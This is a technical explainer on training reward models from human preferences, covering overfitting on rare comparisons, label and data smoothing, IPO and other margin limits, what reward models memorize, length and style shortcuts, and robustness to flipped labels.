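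Part of the gain came from completing more answers within the length limit, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Models trained for one epoch completed 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits the suggestion by Kopiczko and colleagues that repetition brings out abilities the model already has. Too much repetition hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

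Ouyang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2022, when they trained their language model on demonstrations for 16 epochs. The held-out loss began to rise after the first epoch, but human raters preferred the outputs of models trained for longer.

These findings do not carry over directly to reward models. A model can assign a low probability to the exact wording of a held-out solution and still solve the problem, because many different texts can lead to the same correct answer. But the policy trains on a reward model's numerical output, so errors in that output affect what the policy learns.

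### Giving rare comparisons less weight

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Zhu and colleagues show why this works when all options start with the same reward. After one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Even if option 3 wins its only comparison, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1, while option 1's is 731 − 270 = 461. The best option ranks first because one comparison can change a reward only slightly.

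These rewards partly measure how often an option appeared. Option 2 scores −462, far below option 3, although the two are equally worthless. An excellent response that won its only comparison would rank below a mediocre one with many wins. Stopping early was also not enough in Zhu and colleagues' neural network experiments. They chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from ordinary training, but the true quality of a policy trained on it still began to fall within a few thousand steps.

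Their own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Let yᵢ be the label of comparison i, starting at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, and let mᵢ be the current margin of the first response over the second. Each epoch has two stages:

1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the loss −yᵢ log σ(mᵢ) − (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−mᵢ), averaged over all comparisons.
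2. Replace each label yᵢ with (1 − γ)yᵢ + γσ(mᵢ), which moves it toward the model's own prediction.

Their experiments on networks used γ = 0.7. Suppose the first response wins a pair's only comparison, and after one epoch the model predicts a 60% chance that it wins. The label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the best-fitting margin drops from infinity to 0.94. If the prediction is 62% after the next epoch, the label becomes 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.65, and the best-fitting margin drops to 0.62.

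The method depends on a thousand comparisons of the same two options moving the rewards much faster than a single comparison does. With suitable settings, the margin between options 1 and 2 approaches its true value of 1 before their labels have changed much. The single label for option 3 moves toward one half before that option's reward has changed much. If all rewards start at 0, they end up near 0.5 for option 1, −0.5 for option 2 and 0 for option 3, so the best option ranks first whichever option won the single comparison.

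Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, using only one random seed. The loss averaged over all possible comparisons rose under ordinary training but kept falling with iterative data smoothing. They also tried subtracting a larger safety margin from the rewards of options with fewer comparisons, but this did not prevent overfitting, probably because the rewards themselves had no upper limit.

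The neural network experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward and drew new labels from it for the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, the held-out loss continued to fall, and the true reward of policies kept rising. Some of that stability may come from restoring the checkpoint with the best validation loss at the end of each epoch.

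Iterative data smoothing still requires early stopping. In a simplified analysis where all comparisons of the same two options share one label, Zhu and colleagues found that training to full convergence makes all rewards equal. A variant that converges to the correct rewards overfit and did worse in preliminary experiments.

### Limiting the margin

Other remedies cap the margin, regardless of how many comparisons support it. Label smoothing, also a common response to label errors, replaces each label of 1 with 1 − ε and each 0 with ε. The best-fitting margin for a single comparison is then log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε is 0.1. That is still far too large for a slight preference, and option 3 still ranks first if it wins. Label smoothing also shrinks well-measured margins, such as the one between options 1 and 2, which falls from 1 to 0.78.

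The measured effects of smoothing are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares it with plain Bradley–Terry training on two Google models. Smoothing raised the average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 61.1% to 65.8% for Gemma 2B and from 67.5% to 74.7% for Gemma 2 2B. The gains came from safety and reasoning questions. On the difficult chat questions, Gemma 2B fell from 43.9% to 39.0%, and Gemma 2 2B stayed at 48.7%.

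DPO needs a ceiling of its own. Its implicit margin is βh, where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. An infinite margin requires an infinite h for any positive β, so a policy that fits a single comparison perfectly must reduce the probability of the rejected response to zero. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy then has no effect. Identity preference optimization, or IPO, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

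IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is lowest when βh is one half and rises if βh goes higher. At this minimum, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one increase by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, when β is 1, and by a factor of e⁵, or 148, when β is 0.1. The penalty therefore keeps its influence even when every label favors the same response. If a share p of repeated comparisons favors a response, the best-fitting h is (2p − 1)/(2β), so disagreement lowers this value.

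Azar and colleagues tested both methods on a small synthetic problem. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO was prone to overfitting there, while IPO could avoid it. In the three-option example, IPO reduces the distortion but still leaves the options in the wrong order. If option 3 wins its comparison, its target lead is the full 1/(2β), while the thousand comparisons give option 1 a lead of only 0.46/(2β) over option 2. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the IPO policy picks option 3 about 48% of the time, whereas a fully trained DPO policy would always pick it.

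*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that the uniform target is too high for pairs where one response is only slightly better and too low for pairs where the difference is clear. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that neither DPO nor IPO applies the penalty properly, because the preference data contains only some of the responses that the starting policy can produce.

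Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, account for rarity by training several DPO-like policies on separate parts of the data and combining them with a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree. Each comparison can appear in only one part, so it directly affects only one policy. For problems small enough to list every option, the paper proves a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the responses of one good policy, not those of every possible policy.

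Penalties on the rewards are another option, but their effect on the margin depends on what they penalize. A penalty of 0.01 times the square of each reward would stop the margin of an isolated pair at about 3.4. Hong and colleagues instead penalize the square of the average reward in each training batch:

loss = average Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average reward in the batch)²

The penalty does not cap the margin directly, since rewards of 50 and −50 average to zero. But in their experiments it reduced the variation in the length of the hidden states and made reward models more accurate on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on both together. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on complex tasks improved by more than 5%. A policy trained on that model's rewards gave responses 40% shorter than those of a policy trained on ordinary rewards. Its win rate was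 also 7% higher in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses. The shorter responses suggest that the penalty also weakened the length shortcut.

The benefit may depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025) trained reward models for images and text, and tested a similar penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair toward zero, at weights of up to 0.1. Its default recipe omits the penalty.

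## What reward models memorize

Giving rare comparisons less weight makes sense if they are mostly noise. But a rare comparison may be the only evidence about an uncommon kind of case, and a network that doesn't learn from it may score similar cases badly. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate prediction can require storing individual examples, including some that turn out to be useless.

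### Why storing single examples can help

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles. A few kinds are common and a long tail of others are rare, so many appear only once in the dataset. If the rest of the data does not predict the label of one of these single examples, a learner can fit it only by memorizing it.

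The benefit depends on how common the kind really is. A kind with a frequency of 1/n will appear about once in the next n cases, so getting it right lowers the error rate by about 1/n. A kind 100 times rarer will probably not appear again, and storing it gains almost nothing. A single example does not reveal how common its kind is, so a learner that wants the benefit has to store the useless examples too. For correctly labeled data, Feldman proves that

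expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of one-time examples the learner gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets nine tenths of these examples wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error rate. The lowest achievable error rate is about 15%. A preference label has two values, so guessing would add about 4 points with the same frequencies.

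Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared how often each photograph was classified correctly when it was in the training set and when it was not. Being in the training set raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.3 for about 32% of the photographs. Removing all of these lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they identified training examples that each had a large effect on particular test photographs. Without those examples, accuracy on the affected test photographs fell from 72% to 45%. Some of the memorized photographs were unusual and others were mislabeled, as the theory predicts.

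### Which judgments are worth storing

Some judgments recur in many pairs of preference data. Raters who favor honesty will pick the honest answer whether the question is about essays, medicines or shares, and one rule can cover all of these cases. Other judgments are rare, such as when a user asks how a relative died and the rater prefers a response that first checks how much detail the user wants. Most other pairs favor the response that answers directly, so a network may have to store this judgment as an exception.

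The stored judgment is useful only if it also affects how the network judges similar conversations. Feldman calls this link coupling. Without it, the theory would not apply to data in which no example recurs exactly. A lookup table that matches only the exact text has no coupling. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

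For memorization to help, the label also has to be reliable. Feldman's analysis multiplies the benefit of memorizing a label by the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. For a label with a 95% chance of being right, that factor is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. For a near tie, where the label has a 55% chance of being right, it is 0.1. Memorizing a wrong label for a common kind of case can do harm, because the other examples already indicate the right answer. A reward model that used its memory well would therefore apply rules to common judgments, memorize rare ones that most raters would endorse, and use little capacity on near ties.

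### Measuring memorization by leaving examples out

A reward model may score highly on a training pair because it learned a general rule or because it memorized the pair. Feldman's definition of memorization distinguishes the two by comparing models trained with and without the example. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended this definition to text and called it counterfactual memorization. They trained 400 language models on each of three datasets, with each model seeing a random quarter of the documents. Documents built from a common template had low counterfactual memorization because the models could learn the template from other copies. The hardest documents also had low counterfactual memorization because the models predicted them badly even after training on them.

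A low memorization score can mean that an example is easy or that the model never learned it. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) distinguished these cases by plotting performance on each example when it was in the training data against performance when it was left out. Their 40 translation models rarely memorized the noisiest sentence pairs within 100 epochs.

In July 2026 Verhoeven and colleagues applied the same method to reward models. They used PRISM and COMMUNITY, which differ in where the responses come from:

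- In PRISM, users at the start of a conversation scored up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Later responses all came from the model that had won the first round.
- In COMMUNITY, one model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the responses. Verhoeven and colleagues used the choices of about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States.

For each dataset they trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA adapters, leaving out a different set of users each time. Every user was absent from exactly five of the 25 runs. For each pair, they then calculated

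CM = (average probability of the rater's choice in the 20 runs that trained on the pair) − (average probability in the 5 runs that did not)

Suppose the short, honest answer about the business plan gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in the five held-out runs, an average of 0.12, and an average of 0.93 in the other 20. Its counterfactual memorization is 0.81. Other invented pairs would come out as follows:

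| Invented case | In training | Held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole question, where the honest answer is longer | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Business plan question, where the honest answer is shorter | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| A pair that the models never learn | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Any pair, judged by a lookup table | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A lookup table performs at chance on a pair it has not stored, so its counterfactual memorization cannot exceed 0.5. A higher value requires a model that has learned a rule favoring the wrong response on unseen pairs.

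On the real maps, most pairs lie near the corner where both averages are close to 1. The training average is high because three passes were enough to fit most labels. The held-out average is high for the many pairs that follow patterns in other users' choices. Long training also widens the margins, which pushes these probabilities further toward 1. Pairs with high counterfactual memorization are rare. The models correctly predicted 63% of held-out choices on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY, down from 65% and 72% after one pass. Verhoeven and colleagues trained past that point to study memorization, so a model trained for one pass would probably memorize less.

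The score for any single pair is rough. If the predicted probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate of counterfactual memorization would have a standard error of about 0.1, mostly because only five runs held the pair out. Patterns across thousands of pairs are more dependable. Leaving out whole users prevents a user's other choices from giving away the answer, but the score then includes whatever the model would have learned from those choices, some of which is general information about the user's taste. Verhoeven and colleagues report that scores vary much more within users than between them, which suggests that differences between users do not drive the results.

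A smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated scores. The larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. They also cite earlier findings that models memorize less with LoRA than when all their weights are trained, so full training might strengthen the effects.

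### Strong preferences

To find out what the memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added facts from the datasets about users and models. A small network then learned to predict a pair's position on the map from the differences between its two responses. They used Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each group of features contributed. The average sizes of these contributions were:

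| Feature group | PRISM: in training | PRISM: held out | PRISM: CM | COMMUNITY: in training | COMMUNITY: held out | COMMUNITY: CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

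All the features together explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. These are correlations, and the feature groups overlap. If one model tends to write long answers, for example, length and model explain some of the same variation, which the analysis has to divide between them.

Strength of preference is the gap between the user's scores for the two responses. On PRISM, the wider the gap, the more confidently the models predicted the choice after training on it. On held-out pairs, the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. The models appear to use their memory on clear preferences, where widening the reward margin is a safe way to lower the loss. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization and argue that an ideal model would memorize difficult and controversial comparisons instead.

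The training objective may account for part of this. On PRISM, it included the strength of each preference, in a form that Meta's developers had used for Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(m − k)

Here m is the reward margin, and k is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how strong the preference was. (The formula printed in the paper adds k, but it also contains an evident misprint.) A larger k means training keeps pushing the margin up for longer. With k = 0, the push on a pair falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, where the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88. With k = 1, it falls to 0.12 only at a margin of 3, where the probability is 0.95. Strong preferences would therefore end up with higher training probabilities even if the model otherwise treated all pairs alike.

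COMMUNITY is a partial check, because its users gave no scores that could enter the loss. Strength of preference was still the most important feature there, but Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate it from how often different users chose the same response to the same prompt. When six of ten users prefer the same response, the best fit for all ten is a probability of 0.6, so pairs on which users disagree will have low training probabilities however much the network can store.

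A reward model probably also should not memorize comparisons in which one response is only slightly preferred. By Feldman's reasoning, a rare judgment is worth memorizing when its label is probably right, and a strong preference is more likely to be reliable than a slight one. Unlike rare pairs with a clear answer, controversial pairs are difficult because users disagree, so memorizing one user's choice does not help predict the next user's.

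The weak effect on held-out pairs is more troubling. If strong preferences reflect clear differences in quality, a model that had learned what people value should predict those preferences well for new users too. It may do so to some extent, since strength of preference alone explained 30% of the variation in held-out performance on PRISM, not much less than the 36% for training performance. Other features, such as which model wrote the response, may carry much of the same information.

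### Model styles and recruitment waves

On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models' input did not include the language models' names, but the reward models could tell them apart by style and consistently scored some above others. They had learned this ranking and memorized the exceptions to it, so when a user preferred the response from a lower-ranked model, performance dropped a little if the pair had been in the training data and a lot if it had not.

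Verhoeven and colleagues class this as an artifact of how the dataset was built. It is fairly informative, since the reward models' ranking of authors closely matched users' average scores, and a good model usually writes the better answer. But a policy produces all its responses itself, so ranking authors doesn't help identify its best response.

Other reward models have similar preferences. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked responses from several language models, and found that each slightly favored responses from the language model it was trained from or from related models. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data also favored Tulu's responses more than those trained on the Skywork data did. Fein and colleagues studied five reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They found that the scores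 depended on how closely a response resembled particular language models' writing. Removing a single direction from the reward models' internal representations reduced their biases about length and hedging, but not this bias about writing style.

COMMUNITY has only one author, so this shortcut was not available. Facts about the user mattered more, and most of their effect came from users with at most a secondary education. The models predicted these users' held-out choices much less well than other users'. The less educated users did not differ noticeably in English proficiency or in the topics they raised, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized a trace of how the data was collected.

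Because education and recruitment wave coincide almost perfectly, the data cannot show which of them matters. The models also fitted this group's choices less well in training, possibly because the labels are noisier or these users agree less with one another. Memorizing a small group's choices is not always a defect. Feldman and Zhang point out that limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups, since the network has fewer examples from which to learn a rule for them.

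### Longer answers and stored exceptions

In PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs, and in COMMUNITY they had twice as much. The models usually predicted the choice without having seen it when the preferred response was longer or more complex, but tended to get it right only after training on it when the preferred response was shorter. Similarly, they generalized easily to responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases where the user preferred a refusal.

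In a second analysis, Verhoeven and colleagues used no preset list of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data with a few active features at a time, on the differences between the two responses in each pair. On PRISM, the pairs with high training and low held-out performance often had brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs with high performance on both had long, neutral responses that complied fully. On COMMUNITY, the regions of the map were harder to tell apart.

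Sycophancy features did not fit the pattern. They contributed little overall, and held-out performance fell when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question. If anything, these models seem to have disfavored such responses on unseen pairs.

Experiments that change one feature at a time give stronger evidence that such cues affect the scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several cues this way and reports that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", to otherwise identical answers. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer without the doubt to the same answer with it. When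 the correct answer included the doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The direction of a bias can differ between models, though, and several of these five penalized length.

Storing exceptions can also prevent a network from learning a better rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an artificial version of telling cows from camels. In 90% of the training examples, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal. When the examples have no individual details, the network first relies on the background, but it can fit the other 10% only by learning to recognize the animal. It then also does well on new examples. When each example has its own random details, the network uses them to memorize the exceptions. The loss approaches zero, so training doesn't push the network to learn to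 recognize the animal.

For a linear classifier with many such details, Bayat and colleagues prove that training can fit every example and still produce a classifier that judges new ones by the background alone. A similar effect occurs with real photographs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, ordinary training reached 95.6% average accuracy but only 47.2% on the worst-performing group. When Bayat and colleagues emphasized examples that a separate model got wrong without having trained on them, accuracy in the worst group rose to 90.5%, while the average fell to 92.4%.

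In preference data, a pair in which raters preferred a short, honest answer is an exception to the pattern that longer answers win, like a photo of a cow on sand in a dataset where most cows stand on grass. Once the network has memorized that pair, training no longer pushes the network to weigh honesty above length.

### More than a lookup table

The reward models in these experiments seem to fail like a general rule with stored exceptions, which an average score can easily hide. They are clearly not lookup tables, since most pairs lie near the corner of the map where a general rule would put them. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, a model that applies the length rule and memorizes the exceptions will score 100% on the training pairs and 60% on new ones. A lookup table would score 100% and 50%. The drop from training pairs to new ones is similar in both cases, but only the model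 with the length rule confidently picks the dishonest answer when the honest one is shorter.

Preventing the network from storing labels would remove the lookup table but might leave the length rule in place. The network would improve on that rule only if the exceptions then pushed it toward a better one, as with the cows and camels. Preventing storage could also erase rare judgments that are worth keeping. For testing, Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users or all responses from particular models, so that a reward model cannot score well by recognizing who wrote or judged the responses.

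## Random errors in preference labels

Some exceptions in preference data are mistakes, as when a rater misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. A network with enough capacity to memorize every label can memorize the wrong ones too. Even so, when researchers deliberately reversed a fifth or more of the labels in preference datasets, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs often fell by only a few percentage points.

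### Flipped labels and replaced labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Before training, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the pairs. They report that accuracy hardly changed until that share reached 30% to 40%. At 30%, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

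The lower end of that range is worse than it looks, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to 67% if it kept 95.4% of that accuracy, but to 55% if it kept 78.9%. Llama 2 7B had the lowest figure, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% on the same data, so size alone does not explain the difference.

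The flips had a clearer effect on confidence. As their number grew, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5. The models had been overconfident, so on the UltraFeedback dataset this shift reduced the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086 at 30% flips.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the reward margins directly, using the helpfulness and harmlessness data. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average margin halved at about 16% of labels flipped for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking margin.

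Other experiments replace labels at random, which does less damage than flipping the same number. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on comparisons that raters had marked on a seven-level scale, from much worse through equal to much better. They replaced some of the labels with random levels. A random level has a three in seven chance of being on the wrong side of the scale and a one in seven chance of being in the middle, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences.

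| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, as many labels match the original preference as contradict it, so the labels contain no information about it and the scores are close to chance.

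Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels up or down by one level. Their RewardBench averages stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. A one-level move never reverses a preference, so this is a mild test of robustness to label errors. The lowest score came from the model with three quarters of its labels moved and the highest from the one with all of them moved, which gives an idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. The drop from 84.3% to 80.4% at 25% replacement is about the same size as that gap, so it may be partly chance.

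Performance on the training labels also fell as the share of random labels rose. The network had ample capacity to store those labels, but it did not store them all in five epochs.

### Why the majority survives

Suppose a share p of raters would prefer the first of two responses, and each recorded label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the pair. The first response then wins a recorded comparison with probability

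q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If a response is preferred with probability p and random errors flip each label with probability ε, the response is labeled as preferred with probability q. The errors multiply the gap between this probability and one half by 1 − 2ε, so the ranking stays the same as long as ε is below one half. For example, if p is 0.9 and ε is 0.3, q is 0.66, and the best-fitting margin, log(q/(1 − q)), falls from 2.20 to 0.66. On average, the flips change the loss exactly as label smoothing does.

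This explains why accuracy can hold up while confidence falls. For p = 0.9, the formula predicts that the margin halves when 19% of labels are flipped, close to the 16% that Wu measured for the smaller model. It does not explain the 33% for the larger model, because it predicts that margins halve by 25% at the latest.

The formula describes what happens when a model can learn how often each response wins. A typical pair has only one label, which is either right or wrong, so the model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. The simplest way to do this is a majority vote. If n similar pairs should all have the same label, the probability that most of their recorded labels are wrong is:

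| Flip rate | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 25 pairs | 101 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The number of pairs needed for a given reliability grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% therefore requires about four times as much data, which matches the two entries of 0.02 in the table. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a related experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The results followed the same scaling trend as before, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

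A lookup table has no such protection, so if 30% of labels are flipped, it ranks 30% of its stored pairs wrongly. A reward model that has learned an honesty rule from a thousand pairs is much safer, since about 700 labels still support the rule and 300 oppose it. But the same model may have to learn a rare judgment from a single pair, such as the question about how a relative died. It then has a 30% chance of learning the opposite of what the rater meant. Because such cases are rare, these errors barely lower average accuracy.

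Pooling helps a model learn shortcuts as well as values despite random label errors. If the longer response wins 60% of comparisons, it still wins 54% after 30% of the labels have been flipped, so favoring longer responses still lowers the loss. Wu found that the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them about length or anything else, so the preference for longer responses must have come from another source, perhaps the pretrained network.

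Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With 50% of the labels flipped, the picks scored no better than random choices, although the model that picked them gave them higher scores as the number of responses increased.

### When the network stops pooling

A network can perform badly after long training on wrong labels, as Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They made 10,000 pairs of handwritten digit images in which the larger digit was usually preferred. They then trained a small reward model for 100 epochs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and measured how often it gave the larger digit a higher reward.

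| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy (%) | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Accuracy expected from copying one label (%) | 89.8 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 58.0 |

The second row gives the calculated accuracy of a model that judges each new pair by copying the label of one similar training pair. If that method is right 89.8% of the time with no flips, a flip rate of ε reduces its accuracy to 50% + (1 − 2ε) × 39.8%. The measured accuracies are within about a percentage point of this, so after 100 epochs the network seems to have gained almost nothing from having many labels for similar pairs.

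The language-model experiments used far fewer passes over the data, so the models' tolerance of wrong labels depends partly on training ending before they memorize the errors.

### A guarantee for short training

Im and Li (2025) prove a version of this in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for training that stops after a limited number of steps. Their setting is simpler than comparing two essays, because each prompt has one of two fixed answers, such as yes or no. The network represents each prompt as a d-dimensional vector of length 1. Prompts that call for yes cluster around one direction and prompts that call for no cluster around another, at an angle of 2φ to the first. The parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Half of the N training examples come from each cluster, and each label is wrong with probability ε. Training adjusts only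 the network's last layer, using DPO, IPO or a similar loss.

The proof begins with the first training step, which moves the last layer in the direction

w = (1/N) Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the vector for prompt i, and sᵢ is +1 if the recorded label is yes and −1 if it is no. A wrong label flips the sign of its prompt's term. On average, wrong labels multiply w by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it without changing its direction. In a finite sample, chance imbalances also turn w somewhat, but this effect shrinks as N grows. Because training stops early, the boundary between the two answers stays close to where this first step put it. A new prompt then gets the right answer unless it lies far from the center of its cluster.

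The theorem applies when

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the error rate on new prompts is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

The number c is a constant, while C depends mostly on how far apart the clusters are. The limit on the error rate does not contain ε, so flips below the threshold do not weaken the guarantee. Loose clusters lower the threshold considerably, since the factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 when γ is 2 but 17 when γ is 1/8. Tolerating a flip rate closer to one half requires N to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithms, as in the majority vote.

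Im and Li also analyze flip rates near one half. Flipping a share 1 − ε of the labels instead of ε reverses the whole dataset on average, and a model trained on reversed labels gives exactly the opposite answers. The expected error rates at ε and 1 − ε therefore add up to one, so the error rate is one half at ε = 0.5 and rises almost linearly just before that point.

The theorem's constants are far from practical, since its formal conditions can only hold if the two clusters are about 157° apart and the dataset has more than 26 billion examples. The theorem's form is more useful because it shows what should make a dataset tolerant of errors, which Im and Li tested in experiments.

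In simulations with 512-dimensional vectors, tighter clusters and more examples both kept accuracy high at larger flip rates. Im and Li then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements written by a language model for Anthropic's tests of models' attitudes. The average vectors for the two answers were 18.3 apart for statements about acausal trade (deals between agents that cannot communicate) but only 5.1 apart for statements about removing safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates on the acausal trade statements, but soon began to fall linearly on the safety statements. Across three Llama models, those with greater separation also tolerated more flips.

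The answers in these datasets are at most a few tokens long, and choosing between two long responses is harder. The separation also depends on the model, so preferences that are robust in one network can be fragile in another.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Pooling preserves the ranking but still leaves the margins too small. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, restore them by changing the loss, on the assumption that the flip rate is known. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss at margin m. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over right and wrong labels equals the loss on the right label:

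(1 − ε)C(m) + εC(−m) = L(m)

The same has to hold with the two responses swapped:

(1 − ε)C(−m) + εC(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates C(−m). What remains is

C(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the flip rate is 0.3 and the model gives the truly better response a margin of 2. The corrected loss is −1.37 if the label is right and 3.63 if it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × (−1.37) + 0.3 × 3.63 = 0.13, which is the ordinary loss for a right label. For the earlier pair with p = 0.9, flips had reduced the best-fitting margin to 0.66, and the correction restores it to 2.20. Label smoothing with ε = 0.3 would instead shrink the margin further, to 0.26.

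The correction makes the loss on individual pairs more variable, so training needs more data. For a simple class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that is 1/(1 − 2ε) times the bound for clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. Matching the clean-label bound takes about 6 times as many comparisons when 30% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many at 40%.

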